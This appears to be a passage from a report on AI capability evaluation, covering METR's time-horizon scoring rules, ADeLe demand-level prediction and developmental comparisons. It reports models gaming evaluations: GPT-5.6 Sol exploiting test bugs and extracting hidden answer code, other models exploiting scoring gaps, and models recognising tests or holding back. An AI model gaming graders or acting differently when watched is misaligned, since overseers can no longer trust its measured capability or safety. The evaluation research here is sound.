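The rules for marking an answer are also part of the setting. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need, not how long the model can run.

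METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
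|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 67% if those attempts are discarded. The effect is larger on METR's test because the estimate is based on few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the test's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a guess about how it would do on longer tasks that it was never given.

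Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, which an employer would want to know. But it can underestimate capability, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the attempts treats them as Harding and Sharadin treat non-attempts. This would work well if the model cheated at random, but if it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, the remaining tasks will make it look too capable. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get past the grader, which matters for security but is a different skill from doing the task.

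METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The rate varies widely between models too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. The choice of rule would hardly affect Astra's score on those tests, but it could change Gemini's a lot.

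In November 2026, METR published a newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The assessment added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make high estimates steadier, but software can't easily grade open-ended work, so the result may depend more on the people grading it.

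### What a failure shows

Elicitation is the attempt to bring out what a model can do through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. A weak attempt can make a capable model look incapable. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a version of the game TR87, it scored 0%, but it scored 97.1% with a scaffold from researchers at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

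The foundation concludes that success with a specially built scaffold does not carry over to unfamiliar games. BP35 fits that conclusion, but TR87 is a partial exception, because the scaffold evidently helped there even though the game was not among the three the researchers had targeted.

Claude Opus 5 is a more extreme case. ARC Prize scored it at 30.2%, but NVIDIA reports 100% for the same model inside its AVO agent system, and Strands Agents reports 99.95% with the scaffold that keeps a log. The two higher scores are the companies' own figures and measure the model and its tools together. Even so, 30.2% was far below what people could achieve with Opus 5.

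Repeated failure is better evidence that a model lacks a capability, provided the attempts differ in ways that could affect the result. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and that a capable model would still fail in any one set-up 60% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the model has the capability falls only to 38%. After failures in five independent set-ups, it falls to 7%. But if all five set-ups share a flaw, such as discarding the model's reasoning, the last four failures add very little evidence.

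Developers can help outside evaluators avoid such flaws. For METR's test of Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its own scaffold, access to the model's raw reasoning traces, and a "railfree" version of the model. That version presumably had fewer safeguards, which would help distinguish refusals from inability. Even after strong elicitation, a failure shows only that the evaluators could not bring out the capability with the methods and budget they had. Evaluators checking for a dangerous capability should therefore leave a margin in case someone later finds better methods.

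### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. It might follow rules more carefully, look for the grader, or deliberately do badly. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. He thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always recognise them unless OpenAI changes course. That is a prediction rather than a measurement, and a model could recognise a test without behaving differently.

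Models can also recognise a particular benchmark. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier set of grid puzzles, the prompt used numbers and never mentioned colours or the benchmark's name. In its reasoning, the model still matched the numbers to the correct colours, which suggests that it had seen many such puzzles in training.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results will misrepresent its behaviour in ordinary use, and adding more test questions will not correct the error. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and one that holds back will look less capable than it is. Evaluators can give a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. But if the model suspects a test in both versions, the comparison will show no difference even if its behaviour changes in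 real use. Evaluators can also check its behaviour in real use, where there is no artificial setting to recognise.

### The kind of document matters too

Ordinary changes of setting can also alter what a model expresses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. The models made each choice with no stated purpose, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The study covered 15 countries and repeated each comparison 20 times in every setting, presenting the countries in both orders.

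They then compared the settings two at a time, for each model and question. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B the least, with 15. More capable models were evidently not more stable here, unlike on the short factual questions, where answers were more consistent on easier tasks.

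On the four subjective questions, the gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" and poorer "Global South" countries changed by 1.9 places on average. All five models leaned further towards the South when writing a video script and further towards the North when given no purpose. An audit that only asked questions without a stated purpose would have overestimated how much these models favour the North in the other settings. On the two factual questions, the gap changed by only 0.4 places, although the order of individual countries still changed.

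In a second experiment, the models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model valued one outcome relative to another. These estimates gave exchange rates, such as the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another. The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same in every setting, but the exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median.

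The type of document had a much larger effect than paraphrasing the question or changing the temperature, so a test that varied only the wording would have missed most of the instability. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that models do not have a single fixed set of preferences. Alternatively, a model writing a Reddit post may reproduce opinions common on Reddit, much as a novelist writes dialogue for a character. That would explain changes in the subjective choices, but not changes in answers about facts such as a country's life expectancy, which are the same whatever the type of document.

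## Can results in tested contexts predict untested ones?

Results in tested contexts can predict results in untested ones fairly well when only the content of the questions changes. Much less evidence supports such predictions when the language, the user or the software changes. ADeLe, the most detailed prediction method so far, does not measure any of these.

Nobody can test every combination of contexts. A hospital with 10 languages, 5 kinds of user, 20 ways of wording a request, 10 types of problem and 4 software set-ups would have 40,000 combinations to test. At 200 questions each, it would need 8 million answers and would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model. Evaluators therefore test a sample and generalise from it. To generalise, they can fit a trend across models, estimate a hidden ability from many tests, or score what each task demands.

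### A straight line between two tests

When several models have taken both an old test and a new one, an evaluator can plot one set of scores against the other and draw a line through the points. The line then gives the expected new score of a model that has taken only the old test. Suppose the line for dosing problems is:

Swahili accuracy = 0.9 × English accuracy − 10

A model that scores 85% in English should score about 66.5% in Swahili.

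In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared image-recognition models' accuracy on images like those in their training data with their accuracy on images from a different source. The tasks included recognising wild animals and classifying satellite pictures. The two accuracies were strongly correlated, even among models that differed in design, amount of training data and length of training.

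A predictable score need not be a robust one. The model in the Swahili example loses 18.5 points exactly as the line predicts.

The relationship was weaker for some artificial changes to small images and for a dataset of tissue samples. Miller and colleagues suggest a mathematical explanation in which a shift can change how features of the data vary together, which affects how closely the two accuracies track each other. An evaluator can't assume that the relationship will hold for a new kind of shift just because it held for others.

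Language models that score similarly in one context can still score differently in another. In the tests by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B were less than half a point apart on English school mathematics but 9 points apart in low-resource languages. How well scores predict new results also depends on the new test. Skorobogat and colleagues found that scores on a translated mathematics test closely followed scores on English ones but had almost no relationship with users' ratings.

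A more basic limit is that the method also requires someone to have tested other models in the new context, because the line is fitted to their results. It can predict how a new model will do in Swahili if other models have been tested in Swahili, but not how any model will do in a language that nobody has tested.

### Estimating a hidden ability

Item response theory, which Dhar and colleagues used to compare questions across languages, also gives an estimate of each model's ability. A fuller version of the formula adds a slope, a, for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones:

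P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

As before, P is the chance of a correct answer. The model's ability is t and the question's difficulty is b.

A model with an ability of 1 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question with a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, because a(t − b) is 1.5. For a second question with the same slope but a difficulty of 2, a(t − b) is −1.5 and the chance is 18%. If both slopes were 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, so the answers would give less information about the model.

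In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the model's ability from its answers. Suppose the slope is 1.5 and the model gets the easier question right and the harder one wrong. If its ability were 1, the probability of this result would be 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%. If its ability were 0 or 2, the probability would be 48%. An ability of 1 is the better estimate, although two questions are far too few to be confident.

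Once researchers know how difficult each question is, they can give a new model a small selection of the questions and estimate its score on the rest. But Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* that most versions of the method can't predict results on questions outside the original analysis, because their difficulty is unknown. The estimates also depend on which models took the test, so they can change when a new generation of models arrives.

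Translation can also shift the difficulties, in which case an ability estimated in English will not give the right predictions in Swahili.

### What a single score hides

Epoch AI, a research organisation, applies much the same formula to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single general score, so researchers can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks, provided the sets overlap enough.

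The index captures the tendency of models that do well on one benchmark to do well on others. It is useful for tracking overall progress, but it can hide differences between a model's abilities in different subjects. Suppose one model has an ability of 1 in both mathematics and translation, while another has 3 in mathematics and −1 in translation. On questions with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, the first model would get 50% right in each subject. The second would get 88% right in mathematics and 12% in translation. Both average 50%, so a score that weighted the subjects equally would rank the two models the same.

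Researchers disagree about how many numbers are needed to summarise a language model's abilities fairly. In a supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues compare two studies that looked for common factors behind models' benchmark scores. One found three factors, which its researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while the other found a single general factor. The studies were done only months apart and used the same kind of analysis, so their results probably differ because they sampled different models.

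METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, although they grew at a similar rate. A model with a two-hour horizon for software would therefore have a horizon of only one to three minutes for screen tasks. The gap may be different for newer models, but a horizon in one domain is evidently a poor guide to the horizon in another.

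### Scoring what a task demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", describes each question by what it requires of whoever answers it. An evaluator can therefore score a new question before any model has tried it. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each with a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high):

| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| General capabilities (11) | attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
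| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared before; volume, or how long a competent person would need |

A problem about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away may score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A task that requires ten easy additions to all be right has the same quantitative demand as a single addition, but a higher volume. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, depends on the number of answer options.

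As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question with each step up the scale. Roughly one person in 10 could answer a level 2 question, and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated the levels against real people's success rates, so these proportions are only a guide.

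GPT-4o assigned the levels, using the rubrics and three example questions for each level. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 cases, with three people on each, and discussed the larger disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. The raters had worked on the project, so outsiders might interpret the rubrics differently.

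The full set has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the tasks range from law and history to identifying molecules, and only 20 questions are about medical doses. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that needed long answers or had several valid ones. They then removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. These exclusions make the marking more reliable, but the results may not apply to advice, conversation and other open-ended work.

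### How to read an ability profile

To build a profile, the researchers ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated 18 abilities for each model. For knowledge of natural science, the procedure is:

1. Take the questions that score 1 for natural science and no more than 1 for any other demand.
2. Calculate the share that the model answers correctly.
3. Repeat this at each higher level, again leaving out questions with a higher level for another demand.
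4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results.

The ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. (The exact definition is the area under the curve, which is usually about the same.) Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it would get about half the questions right at that level and more at lower levels.

The model's average accuracy on these questions was 62%. If the researchers had included many more copies of the hardest ones, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Ability therefore depends less on the mix of easy and hard questions than average accuracy does.

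Abilities above 5 are less certain because they lie beyond the scale. The fitted curve includes an assumed success rate of zero at level 20, which gets half the total weight, so the exact position of a strong model's curve depends partly on a guess about questions that do not exist yet.

Profiles can explain why tests of the same skill give different results. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where a typical problem has a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning. It scored 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5.

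The olympiad problems make several high demands at once, and the model must meet them all. Its abilities were above 4, so comparing them with the demands one at a time might have suggested a better result. Predicting success on a single question therefore requires a way to combine the demands.

### Predicting individual answers

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. It takes a question's 19 scores and estimates the model's chance of answering correctly. The predictor is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. A tree might first separate questions by whether their logical demand exceeds 3, then by whether they require graduate-level science. The predictor learns these divisions from which questions the model has already got right or wrong, and does not use the model's ability profile.

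The researchers compared this with two predictors that did not use demand levels. One was another random forest, which used the average of numerical representations of the question's words. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, given extra training to predict success from the full text.

They measured the predictor's quality in two ways. The AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a model succeeds on 70% of the questions that the predictor gave an 80% chance, the gap is 10 points.

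The table gives averages from the 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, with more weight on the more accurate models. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the calibration error in percentage points.

| Predictor | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 / 1.1 | 0.810 / 2.2 | 0.747 / 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 / 4.3 | 0.788 / 7.5 | 0.692 / 12.1 |
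| Word representations | 0.805 / 3.2 | 0.740 / 4.7 | 0.480 / 11.4 |

On new questions from known tasks, predictions based on demand levels were no better than Llama's at separating successes from failures, though their probabilities were more accurate. Their advantage grew when the researchers withheld whole tasks or benchmarks from training. On new benchmarks, predictions based on word representations did slightly worse than guessing, probably because the predictor had learned which topics a model was good at in particular tests. Predicting from a model's average accuracy gives every question the same chance of success, so the AUROC is always 0.5, the same as guessing.

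Prediction was harder for reasoning models. The AUROC fell from 0.882 on known tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1. At 0.710, given one question that o1 answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the predictor would rank them in the wrong order about 29% of the time. Zhou and colleagues think there were too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail. If so, testing current models, which are much stronger than o1, would require a harder set of questions.

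Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on known tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. The difference matters because always predicting that o1 would succeed would have been right on 84% of these questions without identifying any failures.

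Some of the predictive power also comes from the way researchers write tests. Zhou and colleagues found that atypicality, volume and unguessability predicted results fairly well without the other demands. A model is more likely to guess the right answer to a question with four options than to an open one, so unguessability helps predict results on a mixture of benchmarks, but not at a hospital where every question is open-ended.

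### Are hard questions for people hard for models?

ADeLe's levels correspond to how many people could answer a question, so the method works only if a question's difficulty for people helps predict whether a model will answer it correctly. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, an earlier paper from 2024 with the same first author, found that it does, but not well enough for people to know when to trust a model.

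The models in that study did worse on questions that people found harder, but they also failed on some easy ones, so people could not safely stop checking the answers at any level of difficulty. Larger models with more training in following instructions avoided fewer questions than early models, and more often gave wrong answers that seemed sensible. People who checked these answers often missed the mistakes.

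Other research also suggests that people are poor at predicting a model's failures. Zhou and colleagues describe one study in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's results, and another in which people who had seen some of the models' earlier answers overestimated how well the models would do.

Separating difficulty into several demands seems to improve predictions. In the ADeLe tests, the predictor gave GPT-4o at least a 90% chance of success on 5,615 of the 16,108 questions, and its probabilities were close to the actual success rates. It could therefore identify a large group of questions on which GPT-4o was fairly reliable, whereas a single difficulty rating had failed to do this for earlier models. But a 90% chance of being right would still be far too low for a drug dose that nobody checks.

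### The parts of context that are missing

A problem's content affects its ADeLe scores through the scales for knowledge demands and atypicality. Changing the dosing problem to a fertiliser problem might slightly change its scores, and therefore the prediction.

Wording has much less effect on the levels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two similar phrasings would typically get the same levels, even if they led a model to different answers. The predictor would give both phrasings about the same chance of success, so it could not identify which one leads the model to a wrong answer.

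Zhou and colleagues used only English questions and English rubrics, so they did not test whether their predictions hold in other languages. Someone could apply the rubrics to a question translated into Swahili, but it might get the same scores as the original. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the demands as what a fully competent solver needs to answer, and such a solver would presumably read Swahili well. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost 50 points lower on school mathematics in low-resource languages than in English, so a predictor trained on its English results could be wrong by that much.

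The scales do not describe the user or the scaffold either. The models answered single, complete questions with no system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts before a conversation). The data therefore don't cover cases where a nurse forgets to state the concentration or software discards the model's earlier reasoning. Zhou and colleagues hope to extend the scales to agents with tools.

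In the meantime, an evaluator could treat the model in each new context as a separate system and train a new predictor for it. Training takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, but she would first have to collect the model's answers in that context, which is the testing she hoped to avoid. Using a smaller set of 6,179 questions, which gives nearly the same ability profiles, would reduce the testing.

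If a change of language lowered every ability by about the same amount, she could estimate the loss with only a few hundred questions. But the loss may differ between abilities. The Swahili copy of Qwen3-8B that Lasbordes and colleagues trained fell further behind the French one on general knowledge than on school mathematics.

### What a predictor must show

Before the hospital relies on a predictor instead of testing in Swahili, the evaluator should check that the predictor works for languages it wasn't trained on. Predicting results on new English questions is not enough. She could train it on results from nine languages, have it predict results in the tenth, and repeat until each language has been left out once. She should do the same for users and software. The predictor should also beat a simple forecast, such as the model's English score minus the average drop from English that other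 models show in similar languages.

The predictor must also handle combinations of changes, because their effects don't always add up. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Claude Opus with different user biographies, adding the separate effects of less schooling and of being Iranian predicts a score of 92.4% for a less educated Iranian user, but the actual score was 69.3%. The hospital therefore can't rely on testing one baseline and then changing one thing at a time, although that would take only 45 tests instead of 40,000.

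Calibration has to hold within each context, because errors in different contexts can cancel out in an average. Suppose half the questions are in English and half are in Swahili, and the predictor gives every question an 80% chance of success. If the model gets 95% right in English and 65% right in Swahili, the overall success rate is 80% and the measured calibration error is zero. But a nurse who asks questions in Swahili would get wrong answers about 35% of the time, while the predictor implies 20%.

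The evaluator must also decide how to score the answers before she compares them with the predictions, because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. She also needs enough cases to detect the errors that matter. If the hospital wants to accept answers unchecked when their predicted chance of error is below 1%, she would need about 300 such answers from real use, all of them correct, to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. If even one were wrong, she would need more cases.

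Even if a predictor fails these checks, she can still use it to find the questions the model is most likely to get wrong and try those first in each new language and set-up.

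## How far does the comparison with human development help?

Research on child development offers good methods for testing language models, but it is a poor guide to which of their capabilities will be robust. Models learn from different material than children do. They sometimes fail at things a small child finds easy and do well at things people learn much later.

### Why early abilities might be the robust ones

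Nearly every healthy child learns to walk and talk, even without deliberate teaching. Reading usually takes years of teaching, and for most of history most people never learned it. If language models were similar, the basic abilities that every model acquires would work in almost any context, while specialised ones would depend on particular training and fail more easily.

The biologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term canalization in the 1940s for the tendency of development to reach the same result despite differences in genes or surroundings. He pictured a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys. In a deep valley, a ball pushed to one side rolls back to the bottom, but in a shallow one the same push can send it into another valley. Walking is strongly canalized, since children learn it in very different homes and climates.

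Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), in *Experience and Brain Development*, distinguished two ways experience shapes the brain. In experience-expectant learning, the brain produces more connections between neurons than it needs and keeps the ones that ordinary experience uses. Vision develops partly this way, because almost every baby sees light, edges and movement. In experience-dependent learning, the brain forms new connections in response to what an individual encounters, such as the layout of her village. Speech draws on both. Almost every child hears people talking, but whether she learns Swahili or French depends on which language they speak. Reading depends on experience that many children never get.

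Some developmental psychologists, such as Elizabeth Spelke, argue that children have core knowledge, a basic understanding of objects, actions, number, space and other people. It appears in infancy and supports later learning. For example, infants tend to look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, as though surprised. Researchers disagree about whether babies are born with such knowledge or learn it very early.

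Something similar could happen when developers train a model. Almost any large collection of English text contains millions of examples of verbs agreeing with their subjects, so a model should learn the rule from whichever collection its developers choose. Because the examples come from so many contexts, the model should also be able to apply the rule in new ones. Far fewer documents explain how to calculate a drug dose, so that skill might depend on which documents the developers choose and work only for problems like the ones in them. If advanced skills depend on basic ones, a model that lacks a basic skill could also be brittle at every skill that depends on it.

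Canalization concerns how reliably an ability develops, while robustness concerns how well it works afterwards. It is reasonable to hypothesize that the two go together, but even in people an ability can have one without the other. Almost everyone learns to walk, yet most people slip on ice. Reading is less canalized, since children have to be taught it, but a practised reader copes with new typefaces, poor handwriting and missing letters.

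### How universal are the universals?

Psychologists have often called an ability universal after studying only a few kinds of people. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) pointed out in *The Weirdest People in the World?* that 96% of the participants in a large sample of psychological studies came from countries with 12% of the world's population. They reviewed evidence that people elsewhere often differ, even in basic abilities such as visual perception and spatial reasoning.

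Upbringing can also affect when children start to walk. In the 1970s, Charles Super studied Kipsigis families in Kenya, who deliberately taught their babies to sit and walk. The babies did both about a month earlier than American babies, but they were not ahead in crawling, which their parents did not teach. So an ability can appear in nearly every child and still depend partly on what people around the child do.

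A researcher who tests 20 language models may have a narrow sample as well. If developers trained all 20 on many of the same English web pages, a capability the models share might come from those pages, and a model with different training data might lack it.

### Do brittle models lack a foundation?

In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) use the comparison with human development to explain why small changes to a task can make a language model fail. They offer the same explanation for Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at tasks people find hard and badly at tasks people find easy. They argue that children build complex abilities on simple ones, while models acquire complex abilities without the underlying core knowledge.

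One of their examples is conservation, the understanding that moving things around doesn't change how many there are. A young child may think a row has more coins after someone spreads it out. Once she understands conservation, she has a basis for learning arithmetic. A model might learn to do sums without that basis and then fail when a problem describes the same quantities in an unusual arrangement.

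Luo and colleagues consider three reasons why models might lack core knowledge:

- People may inherit specialised brain systems that models do not have.
- A model may contain the knowledge in such a scattered form that it cannot use it reliably.
- Models meet simple and advanced material together, while children meet simple things first.

They think none of these would prevent a model from acquiring core knowledge, and they propose training models on many simulated versions of psychologists' experiments. In one experiment, a child looks at three miniature mountains and picks the picture that shows what a doll on the other side would see. This training might help, but a model could become good at the experiments without becoming more robust elsewhere.

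All three also worked on the main test of their hypothesis. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities and used them to test 230 models that accept images as well as text. They ordered the abilities roughly by when they appear in children, following the stages of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of these abilities, from earliest to latest.

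| Ability | People | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88 | 57 | 53 | 53 |
| Seeing what someone else sees | 92 | 55 | 43 | 83 |
| Conservation | 89 | 78 | 70 | 81 |
| Understanding what someone wants | 82 | 88 | 85 | 31 |
| Reasoning about machines | 88 | 85 | 78 | 50 |
| Using tools | 92 | 98 | 97 | 95 |

The two OpenAI models followed the overall trend of doing better on the later abilities. But QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model, was far better at working out what someone else sees than what someone wants. InternVL3-78B, another open model, showed the same reversal. So no single order of difficulty fits all the models.

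The scores are also not enough to tell whether later abilities depend on earlier ones. Three of the earliest abilities correlated only weakly with most later abilities, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the models' advanced skills lack the usual foundation. Yet most of the 12 abilities, including early ones, predicted models' scores on other public benchmarks. Even strong correlations would not show that one ability depends on another, because developers usually improve many skills at once when they build a better model.

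As models got larger, they improved less on most of the early abilities than on the later ones, and they got worse at working out what someone else sees. Describing the relevant concept in the prompt could raise accuracy by over 6%. Some models therefore probably had more of the knowledge than they showed when asked the plain question, which fits the idea that the knowledge is there but scattered.

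A harder test used 45 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair had the same wording, but a change to the picture reversed the correct answer. Some models did well on the original and worse than chance on the altered version, which suggests that they recognised a familiar scene and gave its usual answer. Almost none did equally well on both. This is good evidence that those models are brittle, though 45 pairs are too few to score them precisely.

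A model that fails a question about an ability that humans develop early may still have that ability. To test whether models know that hidden objects still exist, some of the questions used videos of a ball under shuffled cups. A model must follow the cups, remember where the ball is and choose an answer, whereas in many experiments an infant only has to look.

### A more cautious use of development

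In July 2026, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, used human development to sort the capabilities of language models into three layers:

| Layer | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Primitive | perception; attention; memory |
| Constructed | meaning in language; use of language in context; reasoning; emotion; theory of mind |
| Integrative | awareness of one's own thinking; social reasoning and interaction; planning and decision-making; creativity; cultural competence; moral reasoning |

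They placed a capability in a layer partly by when it develops in people and partly by which other capabilities it needs. For example, understanding language depends on memory, because a reader must remember the start of a story to understand the end. When the two criteria conflicted, they gave more weight to what a capability needs.

Fang and colleagues deny that models repeat human development. They use "ability inversion" for models that do well on advanced tasks but fail at basic ones, such as counting. Fang and colleagues did not test whether any capability in a model depends on another, so their layers are best read as a source of hypotheses. An evaluator could test for such dependence with the dosing problem. If a model gets the dose wrong, she could ask it to repeat the patient's weight, then to do the multiplication alone. If it can do both but still fails the full problem, the difficulty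 probably lies in combining them.

They also sorted 15,934 research papers about language models. Reasoning and meaning in language were each a main subject of more than a fifth of the papers, while six of the 14 capabilities were main subjects of fewer than 2%. Researchers therefore have little evidence about how robust several capabilities are, whichever layer they belong to.

### Do models learn in the same order as children?

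Models learn some simple things before complex ones. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) surveys research that examines models at many points during training. One well-studied mechanism, the induction head, continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Okafor" and later "Mrs" again, the induction head makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word. It needs two components in different layers, and the first to form is the one that keeps track of the preceding word. In a study of 34 models, every model with more than one layer acquired the mechanism abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

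Kendiukhov also describes evidence that models learn new facts more efficiently when the facts relate to something they have already learned. In both cases, later learning builds on earlier learning, as the analogy suggests. But this could be true of almost any learning system, and it doesn't mean a model's early skills are the same as a child's.

Language models learn words in a different order from children. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2022) tracked how models learned more than 600 words that young children learn. How often a word occurred mattered far more for models than for children. The effects of word length, grammatical type and concreteness also differed. However, both models and children were slower to learn words that tended to appear in longer utterances.

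For grammar, the match is closer but still partial. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language Acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and compared their progress with the speech of 54 children aged 18 months to six years. The models learned grammatical skills in a consistent order, and some of the stages matched the children's. However, even the skills the models mastered last began to improve at the start of training, so the stages overlapped.

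Researchers can also test whether the tasks that are hard for children are hard for fully trained models. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) compared models that accept images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, theory of mind, completing visual patterns and mentally rotating shapes.

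For larger and more accurate models, the order of difficulty of the six tasks was closer to the order for children. Even so, the commercial models matched the children significantly less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. They did very well on vocabulary and very poorly on rotating shapes, where every model scored close to chance.

Within each task, the match was weaker. Children were relatively better at addition, and models at fractions. Children did better at rotating flat shapes than solid ones, and models did the reverse. Models did worst on mathematics questions that required counting objects in a picture. But GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in one of the analyses right, so the strongest models no longer showed an inversion, at least in mathematics.

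Models were still weak at basic vision in early 2026. *BabyVision* (2026) tested it with 388 questions that needed little language. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7, below six-year-old children and far below the adult average of 94.1. *KidVis* (2026) also found a large gap, using ten kinds of task based on what six- and seven-year-olds can see. These results count against the idea that a model will have mastered the abilities children acquire first, although newer models may do better.

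### Letter puzzles in a new alphabet

A direct comparison of robustness would test whether children and models can use the same skill in a new context. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) did this with letter puzzles in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* If "ab" changes to "ac", what should "gh" change to? Most people move the last letter one place along the alphabet and answer "gi".

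The researchers used five such puzzles, then made versions in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of keyboard symbols. They showed the relevant alphabet or symbol list before each set, so nobody had to know it in advance. About 40 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models took part. Each model attempted slightly different versions of the puzzles in more than 50 runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

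| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
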